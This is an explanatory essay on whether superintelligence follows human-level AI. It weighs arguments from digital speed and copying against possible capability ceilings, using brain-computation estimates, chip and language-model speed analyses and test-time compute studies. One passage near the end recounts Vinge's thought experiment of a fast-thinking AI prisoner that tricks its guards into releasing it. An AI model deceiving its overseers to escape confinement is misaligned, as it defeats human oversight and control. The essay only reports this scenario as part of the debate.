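# Faster Digital Minds and the Limits of Intelligence: Two Arguments about Superintelligence

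## The two arguments and their terms

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is a hypothetical AI that far exceeds the best humans, or large groups of experts, at nearly all cognitive tasks. Two arguments dominate the debate over whether ASI would follow once AI reaches ordinary human ability.

The speed argument is based on differences between computers and brains. Electronic components switch far faster than neurons fire, and programs, unlike brains, can be copied. Once engineers have a program that thinks about as well as a person, they can run it faster than a person and run many copies at once. On this view, superintelligence is then likely. The ceiling argument is that physics, computation, the unpredictability of the world or the weaknesses of present methods may limit what a mind can do. If that limit is close to the human level, extra speed and extra copies add little.

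Almost everyone in the dispute accepts that some limit exists. They disagree about how far above us it lies.

### Human-level AI and superintelligence

Human-level AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), is an AI about as capable as a typical person at most cognitive tasks. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a report from the AI company Google DeepMind, set the threshold at the median human and add that the first system to reach it will already be superhuman at many tasks. AI in 2026 is also uneven across tasks. They cite an AI run that translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks, but they list continual learning and robust planning among the weaknesses of current models.

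Definitions of superintelligence vary more, and the choice of definition affects how easily the speed argument succeeds. An early definition, in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), required an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including social skills. Bostrom excluded companies and the scientific community. They can do things that no individual can, but nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community. His 2014 book *Superintelligence*, as quoted by the online *Superintelligence Reading Group*, required an intellect that thinks far better than people do "in virtually all domains of interest". *The Singularity*, by the philosopher David Chalmers (2010), required a superintelligence to be at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

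Genewein and colleagues define a superintelligence as a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and that finishes perhaps ten times faster. They limit the experts to the technology of 2010 because otherwise the humans could in principle match any machine by building a superintelligence and giving it the problem.

### Speed, numbers and quality

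Bostrom's 2014 book distinguishes three forms of superintelligence, which *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, sets out in brief.

A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A digital mathematician running at a thousand times human speed would get through a year of thinking in under nine hours.

A collective superintelligence is a large group of minds whose joint performance far exceeds that of existing groups. One example would be a million digital programmers, each rewriting a small part of a huge body of software. Such a group is well suited to work that can be split into parts, but performs worse when the parts depend on each other. The guide gives the example of looking up a fact online, where ten ordinary people searching side by side find it only a little sooner than one would, while one person working at ten times normal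 speed finds it ten times sooner.

A quality superintelligence thinks better than humans do, not only faster or in greater numbers. People usually explain the idea by comparing humans with other animals. A chimpanzee would not learn algebra even if it had a century to try, and a mind as far beyond ours as ours is beyond a chimpanzee's might work with ideas that no person could learn.

Bostrom holds that each form could eventually produce the other two, so all three can reach the same results, either directly or by building whatever mind the task needs. Others distinguish speed from quality more sharply. Chalmers treats them as independent, so extra speed alone adds no intelligence. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, called a human-like mind that is merely fast "weak superhumanity" and doubted that a dog's mind, however fast, would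 ever arrive at a human insight.

### Computing terms

Developers train a modern AI model by using a computer to adjust the model's internal numbers, often billions of them, until its outputs fit a large body of examples or earn high scores on practice tasks. Inference is running the trained model to produce output. Language models read and write in tokens, which are short pieces of text, often a word or part of one, so a common measure of their speed is tokens per second.

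The usual unit of computation is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single piece of arithmetic such as one multiplication. The totals are so large that people compare them in orders of magnitude (OOMs), each a factor of ten. Bostrom, for instance, gave estimates of the brain's processing power from 10^14 to 10^17 operations per second, a spread of three OOMs, or a factor of a thousand.

Effective compute is computation adjusted for better algorithms. If a new method trains an equally good model with half the FLOPs, effective compute doubles on the same chips. Genewein and colleagues multiply three yearly trends: 1.5 times as much computation per dollar, 2.5 times as much spending and algorithms 3 times as efficient. The product is 11.25, which they round down to ten, or one order of magnitude a year. The total is uncertain because each factor is.

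Effective compute measures the inputs to AI, not the resulting capability. Genewein and colleagues leave open whether exponential growth in effective compute will produce exponential growth in capability, linear growth, or something in between.

### Where the arguments came from

The statistician I. J. Good had the central idea by 1959. In a report from that year, quoted in Open Philanthropy (2016), he guessed that a useful artificial brain was about twenty years away, give or take a factor of 1.5, and that people could then set a good enough machine to design a better one. His famous version of the argument appeared in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965). Designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, so a machine that far surpassed any person at every intellectual activity could design better machines than people can, and an "intelligence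 explosion" would follow. Good expected computer pulses to be about a million times faster than the brain's, but he still thought the machine would probably need enormous numbers of parts working simultaneously, because the brain has them.

In *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff added the idea of copying. He observed that training the first very intelligent machine costs a great deal, but training the next costs very little because its owners can copy the first machine's memory. He estimated that ten thousand duplicates, enough to match the whole computer science community, would take about ten years to build, and he modelled how such a workforce might shorten the doubling time of hardware. Vinge then brought the idea to a wider public under the name "singularity". Bostrom supplied the hardware estimates and later the three forms, and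 Chalmers turned Good's reasoning into numbered premises that a critic could deny one at a time.

The forecasts that accompanied these arguments have a mixed record. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine before 2000. Vinge said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, and that period has not yet ended. Because the argument itself doesn't depend on any date, a missed forecast is stronger evidence that the forecaster misjudged the difficulty than that the argument is wrong.

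### The speed argument

Put together from these sources, the argument has five premises.

1. People can build a digital mind of human level.
2. That mind can run faster than a human brain.
3. Its owners can copy it, along with everything it has learned.
4. Human-level minds that are fast enough or numerous enough either amount to superintelligence or can build it.
5. No obstacle stops them near the human level.

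If all five hold, superintelligence is likely once human-level AI exists, provided people go ahead with developing it. Chalmers adds the qualification "absent defeaters", by which he means wars, bans, disasters or a lack of interest.

Chalmers gives two reasons to think a human-level machine is possible. First, the brain is a kind of machine, and people should eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. Second, evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so designers with foresight should be able to produce it too, and faster. Some philosophers object that a simulation might lack understanding or consciousness. Chalmers sets this objection aside by measuring intelligence through behaviour alone, because a system with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not it had either.

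Central to Genewein and colleagues' account is the fact that developers have an AI's complete code, which makes it possible to speed the AI up and copy it. The AI does not depend on one substrate, the physical material a mind runs on. Its operators can move it to a better computer, pause it, or duplicate it with its memory intact. The ratio of component speeds is not enough to determine how much faster than a person it would think.

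The step from fast or numerous minds to superintelligence is harder to defend, and there are two ways to make it. The first is to say that a million tireless digital experts are a superintelligence, which is true on some of the definitions above and false on the one Bostrom gave in 1998. The second is to say that they build something better than themselves, as Good proposed. Chalmers identified the assumption behind this second route and called it the proportionality thesis, which says that a gain in intelligence brings at least a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. If the thesis fails, and a 10% improvement leads to a 5% improvement in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on, the machines never get more than about 21% above where they started.

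There is a further gap if the first human-level AI is a simulated brain. Chalmers points out that simulating a brain more faithfully does not, past a certain point, make it cleverer. Creating a cleverer mind would require a different method, though he expects fast copies of the simulated brain would help greatly in finding one.

As for obstacles near the human level, Good thought it "fairly probable" that if anyone could build a machine of ordinary intellect, doubling the cost would buy ultraintelligence, but he gave no calculation. Chalmers gives a better reason to doubt such obstacles, since it would be surprising if evolution had only recently reached an upper limit. Bostrom's hardware comparison, as summarized in *Superintelligence 5*, supports the same conclusion because computers, unlike brains, don't have to fit inside a skull. These are good grounds for thinking that the human level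 is nothing special in principle, but weaker grounds for thinking that engineers will easily get past it.

### The ceiling argument

A ceiling is a level of capability that cannot be exceeded, and anyone who claims that one exists should explain what imposes it. The argument depends on three premises.

1. Something bounds intelligence.
2. The bound lies near the human level, or near the level where AI will stall.
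3. Speed and numbers do not get round it.

If these hold, human-level AI may arrive and superintelligence still not follow.

Both sides accept that intelligence has a limit, so a critic who proves that it is finite doesn't contradict the other side. Bostrom cited the Bekenstein bound, a physical limit on how much information a given volume and energy can hold, while arguing that superhuman AI would arrive within the first third of this century. Genewein and colleagues devote a table to fundamental limits on superintelligence.

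The argument depends almost entirely on where the bound lies, and the two halves of that premise need different evidence. A limit on every possible mind would be permanent, while a stall in present methods would last until someone found better ones. Chalmers listed versions of both as objections to his own argument: people might already be about as intelligent as a system can be, or be at a local peak with no easy path upward, or lack the ability to create anything more intelligent than themselves. He found none of these very plausible and thought diminishing returns a more serious worry. Vinge, though confident, also described what a stall would look like. Computer hardware would begin to level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate increasingly complex design work, and people would remember a golden age that was also the end of progress. That did not happen. Genewein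 and colleagues estimate that computation per dollar has grown by a factor of about 1.5 a year for six decades.

Critics also have to show that speed and numbers fail to help, because a limit on the quality of thought does not by itself limit what a large amount of thought can achieve. This step is missing from many statements of the ceiling argument. Some cases support the critics, since a mind that thinks a thousand times faster must still wait for a cell culture to grow. But Chalmers notes that even a limited gain in intelligence, combined with a large gain in speed, would produce at least some of the effects of an intelligence explosion.

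### Why a distant ceiling settles little

The two arguments can agree on a great deal. Suppose a ceiling exists, but far above us. Then every premise of the speed argument can still be true. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, makes the point with growth curves. Exponential growth often turns out to be the early part of an S-shaped curve that flattens at some height. In the simplest case, a capability A grows at the rate

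dA/dt = kA(1 − A/K)

where k sets the initial pace and K is the ceiling. Let the human level be A = 1. If K is a million, then at a thousand times the human level the ceiling has slowed the relative growth rate by only 0.1%. If K is 2, growth has already lost half its pace by the time AI draws level with people. Both curves have a ceiling, and only the lower one gives any comfort to someone who doubts superintelligence.

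On this particular curve, progress toward a nearby ceiling slows well before the human level, which gives early warning of the limit. Real progress may not slow so early. If the limit comes from training data running out, for example, growth could show no sign of slowing until shortly before it stopped.

The distance to a plateau is also a separate question from the pace of progress towards it. Ord allows that a plateau might lie many orders of magnitude up, but in a July interview with Rob Wiblin (2026) he said that AI improving AI probably will not set off an intelligence explosion, and that AGI could easily be more than a decade away. Genewein and colleagues think a plateau at or near human intelligence is unlikely, at least for collectives of AIs, and say that nobody can yet reliably forecast where the ceiling will lie.

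Headroom is the distance between the best human performance and the best possible performance on a task, and it varies from task to task. Noughts and crosses has no headroom, since a careful child already plays perfectly, but there could be a great deal in designing a drug or proving a theorem.

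## From fast components to fast minds

Defenders of the speed argument's second premise, that a digital mind can run faster than a brain, usually start with the speed of the digital mind's parts. A mind's speed also depends on how many steps a thought takes, how much work each step requires, and how quickly the parts can exchange results. These factors reduce the advantage of faster parts by several orders of magnitude, and how much remains depends on the hardware and on how the mind works.

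### Comparing the parts

The usual figures are in *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*, an excerpt from Bostrom's 2014 book that the research group AI Impacts hosts online. A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, while a modern processor runs at about two billion cycles a second (2 gigahertz), ten million times faster. Axons, the fibres that connect neurons, carry signals at up to 120 metres a second. Light travels at 300,000,000 metres a second, 2.5 million times faster.

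The first ratio compares a neuron's firing with a processor's cycle, but a firing involves much more work. A simple processor does about one operation, such as an addition, per cycle. A neuron combines signals from thousands of synapses, the connections between neurons, each time it fires, and nearly a hundred billion other neurons work alongside it. If the whole brain does 10^15 operations a second, a middling estimate, a single 2-gigahertz processor doing one operation per cycle would need 500,000 seconds, or almost six days, to get through one second of brain activity. The resulting mind would be half a million times slower than a person, even though its components would be ten million times faster than neurons.

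In 2005 the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich simulated 10^11 neurons and 10^15 synapses, roughly the size of a human brain, on 27 processors running at 3 gigahertz. One simulated second took 50 days. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in the Future of Humanity Institute's *Whole Brain Emulation*, put the slowdown at a factor of 4.2 million. Izhikevich didn't have enough memory to store the connections, so his program regenerated them whenever it needed them. Most of the large simulations Sandberg and Bostrom reviewed ran between a hundred and a thousand times slower than biology. They thought this reflected research habits more than any basic limit, because scientists tend to build the largest model their computer can handle and then wait for it to run.

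### How many steps a thought takes

Brains compensate for slow neurons by using a great many at once. If neurons fire 200 times a second, a chain in which each neuron fires only after the previous one can complete at most 200 steps in a second. Bostrom estimates that anything a brain does in under a second can take not much more than a hundred sequential operations, and perhaps only a few dozen. Recognizing a face, for example, has to fit within that limit. Cognitive scientists call this the hundred-step rule, which Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard proposed in 1982.

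The rule helps the speed argument in one way. At a billion steps a second, a process only a hundred steps deep could finish in a ten-millionth of a second, if the hardware could do all the work of each step at once. That is a very demanding condition, because it requires separate circuits for everything the brain's neurons do in parallel.

Adding processors speeds up only the part of a job that they can share. Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, applies a standard formula for this, Amdahl's law. If a fraction f of the work can run in parallel, then n processors speed up the whole job by a factor of

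1 / ((1 − f) + f/n)

When f, the share of a job that can run in parallel, is 95%, a thousand processors speed the job up by just under 20 times, and adding more can never raise that above 20. For a simulated brain f should be very close to one, because neurons are too slow to do the brain's work in time unless nearly all of it runs in parallel. A digital mind of some other design might have longer chains of steps that must run one after another. Sotala suggests that extra processors could still help such a mind by letting it take more into account at once, much as a larger working memory would, even if it thought no faster.

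Fast serial hardware also has uses that a comparison with the brain leaves out. Many important algorithms are hard to split into parallel parts, and a brain can't run them quickly. A pocket calculator doesn't imitate the brain, yet it already does long arithmetic faster than any person.

### A thousand operations per spike

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares try to allow for the work that a neuron does. Their argument is in *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Suppose that doing the work of one neural spike (a single firing) takes 1,000 transistor operations, one after another. A transistor can switch at least a billion times a second, and on their figures the fastest neurons fire a hundred times a second. The advantage that remains is

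10^9 / (10^2 × 10^3) = 10^4

A mind with this 10,000-fold advantage would get through a year of thinking in 53 minutes.

Yudkowsky and Soares say this point concerns what is physically possible and doesn't predict how many operations a detailed simulation of a neuron would need. They imagine a machine with dedicated circuitry for every neuron. The thousand operations cover only the information a spike carries, such as its changing strength along its route, and leave out the computation that determines whether the neuron fires. They concede that nobody knows how many sequential operations that computation needs, but they would be surprised if it needed well over a thousand.

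Existing neuron models provide a rough check. Sandberg and Bostrom list how many FLOPs it takes to simulate one neuron for a millisecond, leaving aside its branches and synapses. The simplest model, which adds up incoming signals until they reach a threshold, takes 5. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, which tracks the flow of ions through the cell membrane, takes 1,200. Over the 10 milliseconds between spikes, these come to 50 and 12,000 FLOPs. If a chip did them one at a time, at a billion a second, the simple neuron would run 200,000 times faster than a real one and the Hodgkin–Huxley neuron about 830 times faster. Chips can do some of those operations in parallel, which would raise the second figure, but each FLOP consists of many simpler logic operations, which would lower both. So the allowance of a thousand may be too small, but even if the true number were 100,000, the mind would still think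 a hundred times faster than a person.

Communication is a more serious omission. At 10,000 times human speed, the 10 milliseconds between spikes shrink to one microsecond, and in that time each neuron's output has to reach thousands of others. *Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025), a study from the research group Epoch, puts the delay for a single message between neighbouring AI chips at about one microsecond. Combining results across a group of chips takes at least 6.8 microseconds, and longer if the group is large. A brain spread across such chips that needed one such exchange between spikes could therefore run at most about 1,500 times faster than a biological brain, however fast the transistors were.

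Many simulations update far more often than once per spike. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) gives 0.1 milliseconds as the typical interval between updates. If every update needed an exchange, the same delay would limit the simulated brain to about 15 times human speed. Simulations can avoid some of this slowdown by computing only when a spike occurs.

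Yudkowsky and Soares's figure is plausible for custom hardware with the neurons' circuits packed close together, though nobody has built such hardware at the scale of a human brain. The figure is much too high for a brain simulated on the kind of chips that AI companies rent out.

### How much computation a brain does

The amount of hardware needed depends on how much computation a brain does, and estimates of this vary enormously. Sandberg and Bostrom base theirs on three quantities: how many things a simulation has to track, how many operations each one needs per update, and how many updates happen per second.

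If it is enough to model groups of neurons, with 10^13 connections between them, then one operation per connection, 100 times a second, comes to 10^15 floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s). Modelling every neuron as a unit that fires or stays silent raises the estimate to 10^18 FLOP/s. A more detailed simulation would divide each neuron into thousands of electrical compartments, about 10^15 in all. With 1,000 operations per compartment, 10,000 times a second, it would need 10^22 FLOP/s. Tracking individual molecules would need 10^43 FLOP/s.

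The highest of these is 28 orders of magnitude above the lowest. Finer time steps account for 13 of them, the number of things to track for 12, and the operations per thing for 3. Almost all the uncertainty is about biology, because neuroscientists don't know which details affect thought. Izhikevich's simplified neuron model reproduces 21 features of real neurons' firing using 13 FLOPs per millisecond. The Hodgkin–Huxley model reproduces 19 and needs 1,200. If only firing patterns matter, about 99% of the more realistic model's computation is unnecessary. But if the chemistry inside the cell matters too, both models leave out something essential. Earlier authors also disagreed widely. One scaled up from the retina and estimated 10^12 to 10^14 operations a second for the whole brain, while another, who believed that protein filaments inside cells do the computing, estimated 10^28.

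Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, asks a question better suited to AI: how much computation would be enough to perform the brain's tasks, by any method, given the right software? A designer who only wants the performance can leave out every biological detail that doesn't contribute to it. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and considered four kinds of evidence:

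- the cost of modelling the brain's mechanisms closely enough to reproduce its performance
- the cost of imitating one part, such as the retina, scaled up to the whole brain
- an upper limit based on the energy that the brain uses
- the amount of communication inside the brain

He found 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s plausible. He thought it more likely than not that 10^15 is enough, and gave less than a 10% chance that the task requires more than 10^21. He described these as back-of-the-envelope figures and noted that it is easier to show that some amount is enough than to show that it is the minimum.

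AI Impacts (2015) estimated a somewhat higher range, about 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s, based on communication within the brain. The estimate assumes that brains have the same ratio of arithmetic to communication as computers, which the group had not investigated.

Carlsmith's numbers are more relevant to the speed argument because the first human-level AI doesn't have to be a copy of a brain. Sandberg and Bostrom's higher levels would matter to someone who wanted to run a particular person's brain as software.

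### One brain at two speeds

Nvidia's H100, an AI chip that newer models have overtaken, can do about 10^15 operations a second under ideal conditions, and Erdil assumes it sustains 70% of that. Counting only arithmetic, these estimates imply that running one brain-equivalent would take roughly the following numbers of H100s.

| Estimate | FLOP/s | H100s at human speed | H100s at 1,000 times human speed |
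|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith: more likely than not enough | 10^15 | 2 | 1,400 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom: spiking neurons | 10^18 | 1,400 | 1.4 million |
| Carlsmith: under a 10% chance of needing more | 10^21 | 1.4 million | 1.4 billion |
| Sandberg and Bostrom: electrical compartments | 10^22 | 14 million | 14 billion |

The Colossus computer that Elon Musk's company xAI assembled in 2024 began with 100,000 H100s. By this count, it could run the first brain at about 70,000 times human speed and the second at about 70 times. It could not run either of the others even at human speed.

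Counting only arithmetic understates the hardware needed, because the chips also have to store the brain's connections and read them. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate that describing all of the brain's synapses would take at most about 50 terabytes, based on 10^14 synapses with 5 bits each. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so storing the synapses would take up to about 625 H100s, compared with two for the arithmetic.

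Reading the synapses at high speed takes even more hardware. An H100 can read about 2.5 terabytes a second in sustained use. If the average neuron fires once a second and the machine reads a synapse only when a signal arrives there, it reads 50 terabytes for every simulated second. That would take 20 chips at human speed and 20,000 at a thousand times human speed. A cruder program that reads every synapse a hundred times per simulated second would need 2,000 chips at human speed and 2 million at the higher speed. So even on the estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s, a thousandfold speedup takes well over the 1,400 chips in the table.

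Some of the same figures favor the speed argument. At human speed, the 625 chips that hold the synapses would use only about 3% of their reading capacity, so with the more economical program they could run the brain at about 30 times human speed for no extra money. At Erdil's rental price of $2 per chip per hour, an hour of simulated thought would then cost about $40. It would cost about the same at a thousand times human speed on 20,000 chips, since the machine would need only a thousandth of an hour. In practice, delays between chips would prevent that speed, because the 10 milliseconds between spikes would become 10 microseconds, and a single exchange among a large group of chips takes longer than that.

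Zanichelli and colleagues likewise identify memory and the links between chips as the main hardware bottlenecks for simulating mammal brains. The problem has been growing, because every two years peak arithmetic speed has roughly tripled, while memory bandwidth has grown by a factor of 1.6 and the bandwidth between chips by 1.4. They mention a team that used 14,000 GPUs, chips of the same type as the H100, for a model on the scale of the human brain. Such models are still far from being minds. The two reference designs whose costs they estimate omit the lasting changes in synapses that underlie learning, so neither could form a new memory.

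A mind may also need much less than 50 terabytes of memory. Zheng and Meister point out that the human genome holds less than a gigabyte. They calculate that a person who memorized information at a champion's pace, day and night for a hundred years, would take in less than 4 gigabytes. If that is all a mind has to store, its memory would fit on one chip. But the calculation counts only what people can consciously perceive and recall, and it doesn't show how to compress a working brain to that size.

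### How fast language models run

Erdil uses actual measurements of language model speed from 2024. They cover Llama 3, a family of models that Meta released for anyone to run. On Nvidia chips, the fastest providers ran the version with 8 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) at about 400 tokens a second, the version with 70 billion at about 150, and the largest version, with 405 billion, at about 56. Groq, which designs its own chips for running models, was generally two to three times faster than the best Nvidia provider.

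Zheng and Meister measure human behaviour in bits per second, which gives a way to compare these speeds with people's. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. A skilled typist types 120 words a minute, or 10 characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist's output is about 10 bits a second. The table applies the same conversion to the models, with a token counted as three-quarters of a word.

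| | Words per minute | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled typist | 120 | 10 |
| Recommended pace for narration | 160 | 13 |
| Reading English | 340–540 | 28–45 |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters | 2,500 | 210 |
| Llama 3, 70 billion parameters | 6,800 | 560 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 18,000 | 1,500 |

In 2024, these models wrote 20 to 150 times as fast as a skilled typist, and about 5 to 50 times as fast as people read. These figures show what was already possible, but they are a poor guide to the speed of the best models of 2026 because chips and models have both changed since. The advantage in writing speed was large, but tens of thousands of times smaller than the ratio between the components' speeds.

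Zheng and Meister found rates near 10 bits a second in many kinds of human activity. Players of the video game StarCraft reach about 10, and competitors who solve a Rubik's cube blindfolded take in about 12 while inspecting it. The rates do vary, from about 5 for memorizing binary digits to 30 to 50 for recognizing objects. Zheng and Meister connect the low rate to how conscious thought seems to handle one thing at a time. Even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one after another. Machines don't have this restriction, and Zheng and Meister expect them to operate at kilobits per second. StarCraft tournaments already require programs to act no faster than a human player can.

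*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026), a paper on brain implants, explains that the figure of 10 bits a second measures how quickly a person settles the outcome of a task. In typing, pressing a different key counts because it changes the text, while pressing the same key harder does not. The figure doesn't measure the processing behind each choice, which is vastly larger. Zheng and Meister estimate that the light-sensitive cells of one eye alone can transmit 1.6 billion bits a second. A language model also does billions of operations for each token, so the table compares the two outputs, not the amount of thought that went into them.

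### What limits a model's speed

A language model normally writes one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. For every token, the chips have to read the model's parameters from memory. Erdil starts with the simplest case, a model on a single chip, where the time per token is the larger of two quantities:

pN/B and 2Nb/C

Here N is the number of parameters, p is the number of bytes per parameter, B is the rate at which the chip reads memory, b is the number of users it serves at once, and C is the number of operations the chip does per second. The first quantity is the time spent reading memory, and the second is the time spent on arithmetic.

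The smallest Llama 3 model has 8 billion parameters of two bytes each, or 16 gigabytes. An H100 chip can read at most 3.3 terabytes a second, so it needs 4.8 milliseconds to read all the parameters. It has to do this for each token, which limits one user to about 200 tokens a second. The arithmetic for each token takes only 16 microseconds, so reading takes 300 times as long as calculating. Providers therefore group requests together, because the chip can serve about 300 users from the same reading with no loss of speed.

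To go faster, providers divide the model among several chips, each of which reads only its own share. But a model computes in successive layers, and the chips have to combine their results several times in each. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 has 80 layers with four exchanges each, or 320 exchanges per token. In a simplified version of Erdil's model, the fastest arrangement uses 26 H100s. Each token then takes about 1.6 milliseconds of reading and 2.6 of communication, or 234 tokens a second. With more chips, the extra communication takes longer than the time saved on reading, so generation slows down.

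Communication delay is also why faster memory helps less than one might expect. When the text is short, doubling the memory bandwidth shortens the time per token by at most about 20%. Groq's chips read memory up to 24 times faster than an H100 but were only two to three times faster overall. Memory speed matters more with very long texts, because the model has to retrieve stored information about everything it has processed so far.

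Larger models are slower. Erdil's rule of thumb is that speed falls with the square root of the number of parameters, so a model four times as large runs at half the speed. Google's PaLM models fit the rule well. The version with 540 billion parameters took eight times as long per token as the one with 8 billion. If developers make AI more capable by making it larger, it runs more slowly on the same hardware. Some newer designs reduce the slowdown by using only a fraction of their parameters for each token.

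Providers can also pay for more speed, up to a point, by serving fewer users at once. This shortens the exchanges between chips but raises the cost per user. In Erdil's full model, five large language models on H100s run at 61 to 128 tokens a second at settings that balance speed against price. If cost is ignored, they reach 106 to 215, a gain of 1.5 to 2 times. Both ranges already include the gain from speculative decoding, a common shortcut in which a small, fast model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them all in one pass.

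So a company with unlimited money could have bought many more copies of a model in 2025, but not one that ran a thousand times faster. Erdil finds that across three generations of Nvidia hardware, speed at a given cost rose by only about 25% per generation. At that rate, a thousandfold gain would take 31 generations. Very large speedups would have to come from a different kind of chip or a different kind of model, such as one that produces many tokens in each pass.

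### Tokens as a measure of thinking

Tokens per second is the easiest speed to measure, but it is a poor measure of how fast a model thinks, partly because models use very different numbers of tokens for the same job. Many now write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Suppose a problem takes a person ten minutes, and a model solves it by writing 30,000 tokens at 60 tokens a second. The model writes more than 20 times as fast as a typist, but it still takes over eight minutes. A second model that needs only 3,000 tokens would finish in 50 seconds at the same speed. Better training can therefore make an AI think faster on the same hardware.

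But when a task involves a lot of reading and a short answer, a model's advantage is much larger than its writing speed suggests. The model processes a document's tokens in parallel, since they are all available from the start, whereas a person reads a few words at a time.

Counting sequential steps gives another ratio. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 produced 150 tokens a second, and each token took 320 stages that must run in sequence, so the model went through 48,000 stages a second. Under the hundred-step rule, a brain goes through about 100 steps a second. By this measure the model was nearly 500 times faster than a person, although a stage in a language model and a step in a brain may not accomplish the same amount.

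The time to finish a whole task is a better measure, because it includes false starts and checking. Genewein and colleagues mention an AI that translated a 500,000-line program in under two weeks. That is more than 35,000 lines a day, far more than any programmer could write. But we can't tell from the finishing time how fast a single mind was thinking unless we also know how many copies of the model were working at once and how long a skilled human team would have taken to translate the same program.

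## What a faster mind gains and where it must wait

Suppose engineers built a mind that thinks like a person, but thousands of times faster. The speed argument works only if such a mind would count as a superintelligence or could build one. The two best-known thought experiments about fast minds seem to support opposite conclusions about this.

### The fast scholar and the fast dog

*On the potential of superfast minds*, by the blogger Milan, quotes Bostrom's example of a simulated human brain running at 10,000 times normal speed. It could read a book in seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. Four hours at that speed would give it 40,000 hours of thought, or about four and a half years without a break. At a million times normal speed, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. The outside world would seem almost still. Bostrom imagines the mind watching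 a dropped teacup for several hours before it lands. That is a little too long, because a cup falls one metre in 0.45 seconds, which would feel like 75 minutes at 10,000 times normal speed.

Vinge's fast dog is the standard objection. The computer scientist Toby Walsh later made it sharper by arguing that a dog will never beat a decent human player at chess, however fast it thinks. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) summarizes his version.

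Bostrom's scholar can already write a thesis, so speed only changes how long it takes, but the dog can't play chess at all, and speeding it up wouldn't change that. The dog example doesn't show whether a fast human would lack anything important. People write down what they have learned, invent notation and build on earlier results, so their knowledge can accumulate over a thousand years of study, unlike a dog's. But humanity's thousand years of study involved a great many people, who corrected each other's mistakes, and a single mind working alone might run out of ideas. Vinge guessed that a merely fast mind would burn out within a few weeks of outside time, although at a million times human speed three weeks would be nearly 60,000 years of thought.

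Vinge also thought speed mattered. He imagined a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than its guards, and he had little doubt that within a few years of its own time the prisoner could devise advice that would trick them into releasing it. Ten years for the prisoner would be about five minutes for the guards. Vinge conceded that a dog's mind might do better at high speed if someone "cleverly rewired" it first.

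### Turning time into better answers

Extra time can improve an answer as well as deliver it sooner. The simplest way is to try more possibilities. Suppose a mind has a chance q of solving a problem on each attempt, the attempts are independent, and the mind recognizes a correct solution when it finds one. Its chance of success within n attempts is

1 − (1 − q)^n

If q is 1%, a single attempt almost always fails, but 100 attempts give at least one success 63% of the time, and 459 attempts do so 99% of the time. A mind that could fit 459 attempts into the time a person needs for one would look much cleverer than that person. If q is zero, as it presumably is for the dog at chess, more attempts don't help.

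The calculation fails if the mind keeps making the same mistake, or if it can't tell a good solution from a bad one. Mathematics is a favourable case because a computer can check a proof written in a formal language. Even informal checking helps. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes Aletheia, a system in which one component writes proofs and another checks them and sends flawed ones back for revision. In February 2026, Aletheia solved six of ten unpublished research problems within the week allowed.

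In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Andy Jones (2021) measured how much search time improves play in Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing tokens to connect their own sides of the board. He trained about 200 neural networks with AlphaZero, a method in which a program learns by playing against itself. The network suggests moves, and the program searches through possible continuations before choosing a move. A developer can therefore use computation to train the network or to search during play.

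On a 9-by-9 board, a program with ten times more training could play equally well with about a fifteenth of the searching. Jones had not expected training and search to be so interchangeable. His explanation was that a search only has to find a good move in one position, while training has to prepare the network for every position that might come up. The exchange also works in reverse, so a program that searches 15 times faster gains about as much as it would from ten times more training.

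That gain has a limit. When Jones increased a single trained program's search from 1 position to 512, its strength followed an S-curve and levelled off. Hex also suits this kind of thinking unusually well because the program knows the rules and can predict the exact result of any move.

### Longer thinking in language models

Language models make a similar exchange when they write a longer chain of reasoning before answering. *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) compared 19 models on mathematics and science questions. Accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of computation, so each equal gain required multiplying the computation by the same factor. Accuracy flattened below 10^16 FLOPs per question on the easier mathematics tests, and at much higher amounts on the harder tests. The early flattening occurred partly because a model that already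 answers nearly every question correctly has little room to improve. The comparison also mixes models of different sizes, so some of the rise comes from larger networks rather than longer reasoning.

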